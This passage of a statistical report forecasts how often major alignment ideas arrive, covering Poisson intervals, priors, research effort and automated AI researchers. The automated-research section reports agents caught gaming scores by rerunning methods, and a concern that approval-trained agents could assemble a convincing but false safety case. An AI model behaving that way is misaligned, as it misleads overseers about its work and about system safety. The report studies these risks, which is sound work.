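These intervals allow only for chance. The strict count could also be anything from 1 to 3, depending on which candidates qualify, and the intervals for those counts together run from 0.003 to 0.88 a year. But changing the count within that range changes the estimated rate by at most a factor of three, whereas the interval for a count of 2 spans a factor of thirty. Settling whether a third developer uses safeguard classifiers would therefore do little to narrow the range for the strict rate.

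### Turning the record into a forecast

The strict interval, from 0.02 to 0.72, describes the data. The 95 per cent is how often the method would give an interval containing the true rate over many repetitions. Porter warns against reading it as the probability that the rate lies between those two numbers. To say how probable different rates are, one also needs an opinion about which rates were plausible beforehand. Porter gives the example of a physicist who has to judge how large an effect might really be when deciding whether to build a new experiment, and a safety planner is in much the same position.

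In Bayesian statistics, that earlier opinion is the prior, and the record turns it into a posterior. The most convenient prior for a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution:

$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{a-1} e^{-b\lambda}$$

It acts roughly like an earlier record with *a* ideas in *b* years. Multiplying it by the Poisson formula gives the posterior:

$$p(\lambda \mid k, T) \propto \lambda^{a+k-1} e^{-(b+T)\lambda}$$

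This is another gamma distribution. The new ideas add to the old ones and the new years to the old years, so the average rate is now (a + k)/(b + T). For a known rate, the chance of no idea in the next t years is e^(−λt). Averaging that over the posterior gives

$$P(\text{no idea in } t \text{ years}) = \left(1+\frac{t}{b+T}\right)^{-(a+k)}$$

We can use the histories of other fields to choose values for *a* and *b*. Without those histories, people usually set *b* to zero and *a* to a value between 0 and 1. With only 2 ideas on record, the choice of *a* noticeably affects the estimated rate.

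### Why years and days gave different answers

The traditional way to forecast from a short record is Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in T trials, the rule gives the chance of success in the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2), as though there had been one extra success and one extra failure. This works for coin tosses, where each toss is a trial, but the rule is harder to apply when events can happen at any time, because it is unclear what counts as a trial.

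Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that the rule's answer depends on how time is divided into trials. In their example, an imaginary region has had no earthquakes for ten years. One seismologist counts the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also have none. Her assistant counts ten one-year trials and finds a chance of 11/21, or 52 per cent. In general, dividing the decade into N equal trials gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches one half as the trials get shorter.

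The two disagree because they started from different assumptions. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success. Before seeing any data, the seismologist therefore thought a quiet decade had a 1/2 chance, while her assistant's yearly trials implied only 1/11.

Each trial can also have at most one success, even if several ideas arrive during it. The 8 ideas on the lenient list fall in only five different years, with three ideas in 2025, so Laplace's rule with yearly trials would include only five successes.

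Sevilla and Erdil replaced the trials with continuous time and a Poisson rate. They then looked for a prior f(λ) that stays the same when the unit of time changes. If c is the factor that converts one unit into another, the prior has to satisfy

$$c\,f(c\lambda) = f(\lambda) \quad \text{for every } c > 0$$

Only a prior proportional to 1/λ does so. It gives equal weight to every tenfold range, so a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. In the gamma formula, this means setting both *a* and *b* to zero.

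This prior breaks down if there have been no events. It piles up so much weight near zero that the formula gives a 100 per cent chance that nothing will ever happen. Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to add one virtual success, much as Laplace did. If they added it only to counts of zero, a record with no events and a record with one would produce the same forecast, so they add it to every count. Their rule for a fixed period of observation is

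$$P(\text{no event in } t \text{ years}) = \left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-(S+1)}$$

Time enters only through the ratio t/T, so years and days give the same answer. For the strict count and the five years from 2026 to 2030, the chance of no new idea is 1.5⁻³, or about 30 per cent. The chance of at least one is therefore 70 per cent. It rises to 87 per cent for the middle count and 97 per cent for the lenient one. (The combination of probe and filter, from January 2026, may already be the first under the middle rule.)

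The chance of at least two new ideas is a good deal lower, at 41, 65 and 90 per cent.

The correction is tiny for this record. Applied to the strict count, Laplace's original rule gives a 70.5 per cent chance of another idea if we count years and 70.4 per cent if we count months. The answer changes noticeably only when the trials are very coarse. Dividing the decade into two five-year trials, each with one success, gives 75 per cent.

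### How much the prior matters

Two other values of *a* are common. Setting it to 1 makes every rate equally likely beforehand and leads to the same forecast as one virtual success. Setting it to 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians derive from how much information a count carries about the rate. The Jeffreys prior gives the same results whether we describe the problem by the rate, its logarithm or the average wait.

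| Prior | Value of *a* | Strict, 2 ideas | Middle, 4 ideas | Lenient, 8 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | 0 | 56% | 80% | 96% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 64% | 84% | 97% |
| Uniform, or one virtual success | 1 | 70% | 87% | 97% |

Each percentage is the chance of at least one new idea in five years. Changing the prior shifts the strict forecast by 15 percentage points before rounding and the lenient forecast by just over one.

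Treating 0.2 a year as the true rate gives 63 per cent. The posterior from the scale-invariant prior has the same average rate but gives only 56 per cent, because it allows for the possibility that the true rate is far below 0.2 and the two ideas were luck. Adding a virtual success raises the average rate from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, which is enough to bring the probability above 63 per cent.

All three priors set *b* to zero, so the forecast always depends only on t/T, and Sevilla and Erdil's argument from units does not settle which prior to use. Only the scale-invariant prior meets their condition that the prior itself must not change when the units do, but adding the virtual success then gives the forecast in the bottom row of the table. They acknowledge that this result is aggressive, though no more so than Laplace's rule.

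The uniform prior is hard to defend as a belief about rare ideas, because it makes a rate between 0.1 and 1 ten times as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1. So 70 per cent looks like the high end of the strict forecast. But people are slow to recognise such ideas, so the count of 2 may be too low.

Garwood's exact interval is wide enough to cover this disagreement. Its lower limit matches the one from the scale-invariant prior, and its upper limit matches the one from the uniform prior. For the strict rule, the 95 per cent range is 0.02 to 0.56 with the scale-invariant prior and 0.06 to 0.72 with the uniform prior, so Garwood's interval is 0.02 to 0.72.

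The prior matters most when no events have been observed. No idea on the list solves the hard version of alignment that Richard Ngo describes, in which a method must keep working however capable the system becomes. With none in ten years, the exact interval shows only that the rate is probably below 0.37 a year. Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a 33 per cent chance of such an idea within five years, and the Jeffreys prior gives 18 per cent. Neither figure is much evidence about alignment, because only the prior keeps them above zero. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

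### Where the window starts

A record that begins with an event needs to be treated differently. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, which happened in February 2010, April 2014 and September 2015. Someone writing in mid-2022 who knows only these dates has a record of about 12 years. It contains three earthquakes, but it was certain to contain the 2010 one because the record starts with it.

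The gaps show what the record can teach. In whole years, there was a gap of four years, then one of a year, then seven years without an earthquake. The likelihood is

$$\lambda e^{-4\lambda} \times \lambda e^{-\lambda} \times e^{-7\lambda} = \lambda^2 e^{-12\lambda}$$

This has only two factors of λ, so it is the likelihood for two earthquakes in 12 years. With the scale-invariant prior, it implies a 62 per cent chance of another by 2030. Counting the first earthquake would raise the chance to 77 per cent.

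The alignment list could have the same problem, since histories of the field often begin with the 2017 work on human preferences. If the record began with that paper in June 2017, it would cover 8.5 years and contain one further idea under the strict rule, giving an estimate of 1 ÷ 8.5 = 0.12 a year. Counting the 2017 paper too would double the estimate to 0.24.

The window starts on 1 January 2016 because it covers the ten most recent complete calendar years. That date doesn't depend on when any idea arrived, so every idea in the window counts, and so does the year and a half before the first one. The end date shouldn't depend on when ideas arrived either. Extending the window by a month to include the combination of probe and filter would raise the middle rate from 0.40 to 0.50 only because the end date had been moved to include it.

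If the count starts later, in 2020, there is one idea through 2025 under the strict rule, three under the middle rule and seven under the lenient rule. Those counts give rates of 0.17, 0.50 and 1.17 ideas a year. The strict rate barely changes, but the lenient rate rises by nearly half, which suggests that a constant rate may not suit the lenient list.

### Learning from a first event

How much can anyone learn from the very first event? Kipping (2021), in *Black Swans in Astronomical Data*, worked this out for astronomers who see something unprecedented and want to know when it will happen again. Suppose the first sighting took a time t₁ from the start of the observations. With the scale-invariant prior, the posterior for the rate is

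$$p(\lambda \mid t_1) = t_1 e^{-\lambda t_1}$$

This is the gamma distribution again, for one event in t₁ years. (Kipping also calls his prior the Jeffreys prior. The name refers to a method, which gives 1/λ when the data are a waiting time and 1/√λ when they are a count.) The rate has a 50 per cent chance of being below 0.69/t₁ and a 99 per cent chance of being below 4.6/t₁. If observers then wait for a further time t₂, the chance that they see no repeat is

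$$P(\text{no repeat by } t_2) = \frac{1}{1+t_2/t_1}$$

Astronomers have an even chance of a second sighting within another t₁. For a 90 per cent chance they have to wait 9t₁, and for a 99 per cent chance they have to wait 99t₁. The average wait is infinite, because the rate might be close to zero.

Kipping tried the formula on TESS, a space telescope that continuously monitors large areas of sky. After 186 days, it recorded its first case of a black hole tearing apart a star. The next came 530 days later, 2.85 times the first wait. The formula gives a 26 per cent chance of a wait at least that long, so the delay was unremarkable.

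Under the strict rule, the first alignment idea arrived about 1.4 years after the start of 2016. Kipping's formula would have given an even chance of another by late 2018, and a 90 per cent chance by mid-2030. The next one, AI feedback guided by written principles, appeared in December 2022, 5.5 years after the first. Under the formula, the chance of waiting at least that long was about 21 per cent. That wait fits a constant rate well enough, but a single gap could hardly have ruled one out.

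The formula requires the observing conditions to stay the same, and Kipping chose TESS partly for that reason. Conditions in alignment research have changed because the number of people working on it has grown. Kipping notes that the same mathematics works if we measure effort instead of time.

He also warns against applying the formula to the origin of life. Nobody would be here to ask how easily life starts if it had not started on Earth. A milder version of this problem affects alignment, because few people would try to estimate how often cost-changing ideas arrive if there had never been one. If a count of zero could not have led to an estimate, the maximum-likelihood rate is the solution of

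$$\frac{\lambda T}{1-e^{-\lambda T}} = k$$

This lowers the strict rate from 0.20 to 0.16 a year. The middle rate falls only to 0.39, and the lenient rate does not noticeably change.

### Ideas that build on each other

These formulas all assume that ideas arrive independently, but some of the ideas did not. AI feedback and direct preference optimisation both build on the 2017 work on human-feedback training and would have made little sense before it.

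A simple statistical test doesn't detect this clustering. In a Poisson process, where ideas arrive independently at a constant rate, the variance of the yearly counts equals their average. For the lenient list, the counts from 2016 to 2025 are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 3. Their average is 0.8 and their variance is 1.07, a ratio of 1.33. A Poisson process would produce a ratio at least this high about one time in five. But with ten years of data, the test could detect only very strong clustering.

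The test also doesn't use the order of the years, so its result doesn't depend on how many of the ideas are recent. Recent ideas could be more common because the rate is rising or because ideas prompt further ideas. Eight dates are too few to distinguish these explanations.

We can avoid the dependence by counting families of ideas. If we put AI feedback and direct preference optimisation in the human-preference family, the counts fall to 1, 2 and 6.

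| | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ideas | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Families | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Families per year, 95% interval | 0.003 to 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.72 | 0.22 to 1.31 |
| Chance of a new family in five years | 56% | 70% | 94% |

The last row uses Sevilla and Erdil's rule, so unlike the earlier forecasts, it counts only ideas that start a new family. A further improvement to human-feedback training would not count. The rate for families is more relevant to someone who believes that current methods will fail on more capable systems and that alignment needs a fresh start. It is less relevant to someone who only wants costs to fall, because merging methods into families leaves out savings that developers made.

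Another option is to keep the original counts and widen the interval. If families arrive independently and family *i* contains mᵢ ideas, a rough estimate of the variance of the total is the sum of the mᵢ². The middle list has one family of three ideas and one of a single idea, so the variance is 3² + 1² = 10, compared with 4 if all four ideas were independent. The standard error of the count rises from 2 to 3.2, and the list carries about as much information as 1.6 independent ideas. Its interval should therefore span more than the thirtyfold range for the strict count. The lenient list carries about as much information as 4.6 independent ideas.

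That calculation is crude, because one family of three is weak evidence of how large families usually get. The counting rules may also create dependence in the opposite direction. An idea has to beat the cheapest method already available, so each success makes it harder for a similar idea to qualify soon afterwards. This would space the ideas more evenly than a Poisson process does. Among the candidates, though, the later ideas seem to have gained more from the 2017 work than they lost by competing with it.

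### How many ideas would be enough

The standard error of a Poisson count is about √k, so as a fraction of the count it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Halving the relative error therefore takes four times as many ideas. The error is 71 per cent for 2 ideas, 50 per cent for 4 and 35 per cent for 8. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so estimating the rate to within roughly 50 per cent takes 16 ideas. The exact interval is a little lopsided. For 16 events, McGill University's table gives limits of 9.15 and 25.98, which are 43 per cent below and 62 per cent above the estimate.

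| Rule | Years until 16 ideas | Years until 64 ideas, for about ±25% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, 0.2 a year | 80 | 320 |
| Middle, 0.4 a year | 40 | 160 |
| Lenient, 0.8 a year | 20 | 80 |

At the middle rate, the record would reach 16 ideas around the end of 2055, but another ten years with 4 more ideas would already narrow the middle interval from 0.11–1.02 to 0.17–0.79. A run of years with no ideas would also be informative. If nothing passed the strict rule before the end of 2030, the strict estimate would fall to 2 ÷ 15 = 0.13 a year, and its upper limit from 0.72 to 0.48.

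In US mortality data from 1989 to 2022, the CDC, the national public health agency, treated fewer than 20 deaths as too few for a crude or age-specific death rate and printed an asterisk instead. At the middle rate, collecting 20 ideas would take 50 years. A newer standard from the CDC's National Center for Health Statistics (2023) is based on both sample size and the relative width of the confidence interval. The alignment counts would do badly on width too, since even the lenient interval is about one and a half times as wide as the rate.

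Lowering the threshold, perhaps to a saving of 20 per cent, would add dozens of events and give a narrow interval, but for the rate of all savings above that threshold. Converting this into the rate of large savings would require the power-law exponent, which is still unknown.

Clustering makes the wait even longer. If future ideas come in families like those on the middle list, the variance is two and a half times what it would be if ideas arrived independently. Estimating the rate to within about 50 per cent would then take 40 ideas, which at 0.4 a year means waiting a century.

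## Whether to count years or research effort

The rates so far divide the number of ideas by calendar years, so 2016 counts as much as 2025, although several times as many people worked on alignment in 2025. If ideas come from research, dividing by the amount of research may be better. That choice can change the forecast for the next five years almost fourfold.

### How fast the field has grown

In 2025 Stephen McAleese listed 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimated that they employed the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers. He found the organisations with an AI search tool, checked their websites himself, and guessed the size of each team from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. In the curve he fitted, the number of researchers grew by 21 per cent a year, doubling every 3.6 years. He also counted about 500 people in policy, governance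 and advocacy, who are unlikely to invent training methods.

McAleese's figures for earlier years are less reliable, because he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it is now. For example, his table gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010. A reader who knew the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people worked in it then, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. If the early numbers are too high, the field has grown faster than 21 per cent a year. The count also misses people who work on safety at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, including many university groups.

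Adding up his table year by year gives about 3,600 person-years of technical work by the end of 2025, 3,100 of them inside the ten-year window. Cumulative effort therefore rose almost eightfold during the window. In 2022 McAleese assumed instead that each organisation starts with one person and grows steadily to its present size. With the newer table, that assumption gives a fourteenfold rise.

In the first version, an average of 310 people worked in the field during the window, about half of today's number. If ideas arrive in proportion to effort, the strict rate of 0.2 a year is too low for a field of today's size, and the current rate is closer to 0.4.

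Dearnaley's total of roughly 10,000 person-years is the middle of a range from 3,600 to 27,000. It covers a longer period, starting in 2001, and more people, including anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety. He asked language models for several estimates, some based mainly on McAleese's data and some on wider searches, then took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum. Two of ChatGPT's estimates reached 23,000 and 26,000, but none of Claude's exceeded 12,600, and Dearnaley could not find a clear reason for the difference.

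With a range that wide, the strict count of 2 could mean one idea per 1,800 person-years or one per 13,500. This uncertainty matters less for a forecast, which uses only the ratio of future effort to past effort. An error that inflates every year by the same factor therefore cancels out, but one that affects some years more than others, like McAleese's assumption about early staff, does not.

### One example, three forecasts

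This example uses the strict count of 2 ideas in ten years. It assumes that total effort rose tenfold over that time, which is between the two figures from McAleese's table, and that effort over the next five years will be 1.5 times the total for all the years before them. Growth of about 20 per cent a year would produce that much effort.

With a constant yearly rate, effort is irrelevant, and we expect 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 new idea. If ideas are proportional to effort, we expect 2 × 1.5 = 3.0. (This divides by all effort so far. Leaving out the tenth that came before 2016, because nobody counted ideas from those years, raises the forecast to 3.3.)

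The third possibility is that returns are logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase in total effort yields the same number of ideas. The last tenfold increase yielded 2. The next five years raise the total by a factor of 2.5, which gives

$$2\times\frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 10}=0.80$$

| How ideas depend on effort | Expected ideas, 2026–2030 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (constant yearly rate) | 1.0 | 63% |
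| In proportion | 3.0 | 95% |
| With the square root of total effort | 1.7 | 82% |
| With the logarithm of total effort | 0.8 | 55% |

These chances leave out the uncertainty in each rate, which is estimated from only 2 ideas. The expected numbers are twice as large for the middle count and four times as large for the lenient count.

The logarithmic forecast is lower than the constant one, even though the field is still growing, because growth slows in this example. A tenfold rise in ten years requires growth of 26 per cent a year, and the forecast assumes only 20 per cent. If total effort kept growing at the earlier rate, both models would forecast 1.0.

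### The case for diminishing returns

Researchers usually solve the easier problems first. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* shows how logarithmic returns can follow from not knowing how hard a problem is. Suppose somebody believes that one missing idea will take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years to find, and gives equal weight to each tenfold range in between. Then every doubling of total effort within that range has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the field has already spent 10,000 person-years without finding the idea, the range below 10,000 is ruled out, and the next doubling has a 15 per cent chance.

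Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on how to set research priorities, extended the argument from a single problem to a whole field. If a field contains many unrelated problems of very different difficulty, he argues, progress should grow with the logarithm of the resources spent, at least over a reasonable range. A field whose funding grows exponentially would then make steady progress. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed much the same pattern.

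The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), an economics paper that divides research output by the number of researchers. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher fell by about 6.8 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues also found that it fell by about 5 per cent a year for seed yields, and 41-fold since the 1930s for the US economy as a whole.

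If alignment research lost 6.8 per cent of its productivity each year while the field grew by 21 per cent, the rate of new ideas would still rise by about 13 per cent a year. But Bloom and colleagues suspect that productivity in semiconductor research fell so quickly because research effort rose so quickly. If so, the decline depends more on effort than on time, and researchers in a fast-growing field like alignment would use up the easy ideas sooner.

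The result also depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues define it as a proportional gain, such as 1 per cent more transistors. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose 64,197-fold over the same period. They also object that Bloom and colleagues switched definitions for medicine, counting years of life saved. The proportional definition is the natural one for alignment, because a cost-changing idea cuts a cost by some factor, whatever the cost was before. The semiconductor result is therefore a fair warning for alignment, though it covers all improvements combined and the alignment counts include only large ones.

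Alignment might also be too young for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt says that returns may be higher at the start of a field, and cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with its square root in new ones. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of contributors measures progress well. Using the square root in the example gives 1.7 ideas, about halfway between the logarithmic and proportional forecasts.

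Nate Soares makes a different argument against simply counting researchers. He thinks a skilled newcomer with a vision of their own tends to start a new line of work and does little to speed up the existing ones, so four times as many researchers would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. This is a good reason to doubt that hiring shortens the wait for any particular idea, but it is less clear how hiring affects the total number of ideas. If each newcomer opens a new line of work, and a fixed share of those lines leads to one of the ideas this report counts, the number of ideas could still grow in proportion to the number of newcomers.

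### Ideas that had to wait for better models

Some ideas may depend less on the number of researchers than on the AI systems available to them. AI feedback needs a model that can judge an answer against a written principle. Safeguard classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes. Deliberative alignment and reading a model's written reasoning both need models that reason in writing before they answer. These are four of the eight ideas on the lenient list, and even many more researchers could not have tried them on the models of 2016. Paul Christiano's 2017 prototype with language models and his early hopes for debate also fit this view.

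If most ideas only become possible once suitable models exist, neither years nor person-years measure exposure well, because research done before then could not have produced them. A new kind of model might make several ideas possible within a year or two, and few more might arrive until the next new kind of model. The forecast would then depend mainly on how fast AI advances. Guzey and colleagues make the related point that, in technology generally, ideas can get harder to find within each narrow area while earlier inventions keep opening new areas.

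But better models alone are rarely enough. Direct preference optimisation came from algebra that someone could have done years earlier, although few people would have had a use for it before developers were training language models on human preferences.

### Testing for a trend

If ideas arrived in proportion to research effort, and effort rose tenfold at a steady pace over the window, about three quarters of the ideas should fall in 2021–2025, on average. If ideas arrived at a constant yearly rate, only half should.

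Under the middle rule, 3 of the 4 ideas date from the second half. If ideas arrived at a constant rate, the probability of at least 3 falling there would be 5/16, or 31 per cent, so the middle list is no evidence of a trend. Under the lenient rule, 7 of the 8 ideas date from the second half, and the probability of at least 7 doing so at a constant rate is only 3.5 per cent.

| Rule | Ideas in 2021–2025 | Chance of at least that many, constant rate | Chance of exactly that many, constant rate | Chance of exactly that many, proportional to effort |
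|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 of 2 | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| Middle | 3 of 4 | 31% | 25% | 42% |
| Lenient | 7 of 8 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 27% |

The last two columns show how strongly the dates favour one model over the other. The strict list slightly favours a constant rate. The middle list favours effort by a factor of 1.7, which is very weak evidence. The lenient list favours effort by a factor of 8.5, which would be meaningful evidence if the list were not biased towards recent ideas. It probably is, because list-makers tend to overrate them. If an idea from the second half of the decade were twice as likely to be listed as one from the first, a constant rate would put 7 or more of the 8 ideas in the second half about 20 per cent of the time.

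Even if ideas clearly bunched in later years, that would not show that growing research effort was the cause. Ideas would also bunch late if they built on earlier ideas or had to wait for capable models. Logarithmic returns to effort are even harder to detect. When effort grows by a steady percentage each year, they produce a constant yearly rate of ideas, so no set of dates could distinguish them from a constant rate that doesn't depend on effort.

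It would take about 23 ideas to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from one half to three quarters, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Under the strict rule, the next five years could distinguish the models better than the last ten did, because their forecasts are now further apart. The chance of four or more new ideas by the end of 2030 is 35 per cent if ideas are proportional to effort and 2 per cent if the rate is constant. The chance of no new ideas is 5 per cent if they are proportional to effort and 37 per cent if the rate is constant. Two new ideas would barely help to distinguish the models, because the chances are similar, at 22 and 18 per cent.

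### AI agents as alignment researchers

Person-years may soon be a poor measure of effort because AI systems have begun to do some of the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial from April in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one. The task is a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent after five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

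Their best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on programming. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. That trial tested only one method, with a simple way of scoring it.

The larger study came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of agents ten faults to reduce, one at a time:

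- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs
- power seeking
- deception
- claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored
- hiding uncertainty

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code, and the agent then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train a small open model. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

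$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{score before}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if the score on any one test does not improve. The program rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use data from the tests.

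The best method for each of the ten faults closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap and also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training, and each human cost $150 an hour.

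Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The humans got one attempt and never saw a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods for each fault. If 150 equally good methods had noisy scores, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true quality by luck alone. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while passing the check on general abilities. The most striking figures Anthropic reports are that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the humans 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

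In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples, while published methods for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

A saving that large would easily pass the strict rule's tenfold test if it held up. But the early version had already learned from some alignment data, and the trial measured only the ten faults, using the same automated audit the agent had been trying to improve scores on. Chen and colleagues did not check whether gains like these last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

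### More ideas or more tests

The agents mostly improved on known methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a technique that had already been published. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, mostly direct preference optimisation, which dates from 2023 and is on the middle list. These improvements are useful, but a better version of a listed idea counts as a new idea only if it passes the saving test on its own.

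The agents can produce new methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. The novel method did much better than the usual one in simulated conversations designed to provoke power seeking, but worse in those designed to provoke sycophancy. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to their results.

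Anthropic suggested after the April trial that running enough cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. Research would then be limited by checking results rather than by thinking of ideas. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher who works on taking networks apart into understandable pieces takes the opposite view, that good ideas are the main constraint and agents help by running the experiments between them. The researcher first expected better tools to speed up this work by a factor of 3 to 5. Two months later, the team had moved from toy models to real ones, where tests take longer and the results are harder to interpret, and the researcher lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2.

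Simple arithmetic gives similar numbers. If testing takes 80 per cent of a team's time and agents make it ten times faster, all the work takes 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speedup of 3.6. If testing takes half of the team's time, the speedup is 1.8, and even instant tests could not raise it above 2.

Agents built on the same model also tend to have the same thoughts. In April they quickly settled on similar ideas unless Anthropic gave each one a different starting point. For correlated attempts, a standard formula puts the number of effectively independent ones at

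$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of attempts and ρ the correlation between them. Even with a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred attempts are worth about nine independent ones, and a thousand are worth about ten. Nobody has measured the correlation for alignment ideas, so this only shows how quickly extra copies could stop helping.

The mistakes may be correlated too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks with a clear test of success from tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The August study dealt only with the first kind. On the second kind, agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues worry that many such results could add up to a convincing but false case that a system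 is safe. A count of ideas could likewise include many savings that later turn out to be unreal. In the August study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those 39 were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

So agent-hours are a risky measure of exposure. At the April price of about $22 an hour, $10 million would buy about 450,000 hours, or 250 person-years, which is more than 40 per cent of what the whole field supplies in a year by McAleese's estimate. If agents helped to raise total effort tenfold by 2030, the expected number of new ideas, starting from the strict count, would be 2 under the logarithmic model and 18 under the proportional model. Until there is evidence that agents find ideas as often as people do, it is safer to record their hours separately and forecast from human effort alone.

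## Which other histories to compare with

The alignment record alone narrows the strict rate only to between 0.02 and 0.72 ideas a year. Older fields have longer records, so a forecaster can start from the rate in one of them and adjust it using the alignment record, though choosing the field is hard.

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old mountaineer who has never smoked will die this year. The estimate will differ depending on whether the insurer uses the death rate for 60-year-olds, for mountaineers, or for people who have never smoked. Combining the groups doesn't help much, because too few people belong to all three to give a reliable rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate.

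Alignment research is a technology, a branch of computer science and a young field of safety engineering. Depending on which history one compares it with, the starting rate ranges from about one major advance every thousand years to one every five years.

### Jumps in 38 technological trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, investigated how often a technology jumps ahead of its own trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of ordinary progress. In its example, a quantity had been growing by 2 a year until it reached 600, then rose to 800 over the next five years. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs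 from it.

The researchers found 14 large, robust jumps in 12 trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces them to ten events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
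- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that works above 90 kelvin

Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of her article and 38 at the end. AI Impacts' main page uses 38 throughout, which is probably right. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because 12 trends are 32 per cent of either number.

That 32 per cent is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps, partly by asking the public for suggestions. It describes the result as a loose upper bound. The yearly rate also depends on how one averages. Averaging the trends' individual rates gives 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, whereas AI Impacts puts the rate across all the years of all the trends at around 0.0002. For example, if one trend has a single jump in 50 years and another has a single jump in 5,000, the average of their rates is about one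 jump a century. Pooled, they have two jumps in 5,050 years, or about one every 2,500 years, because the long, badly recorded trend accounts for nearly all the years.

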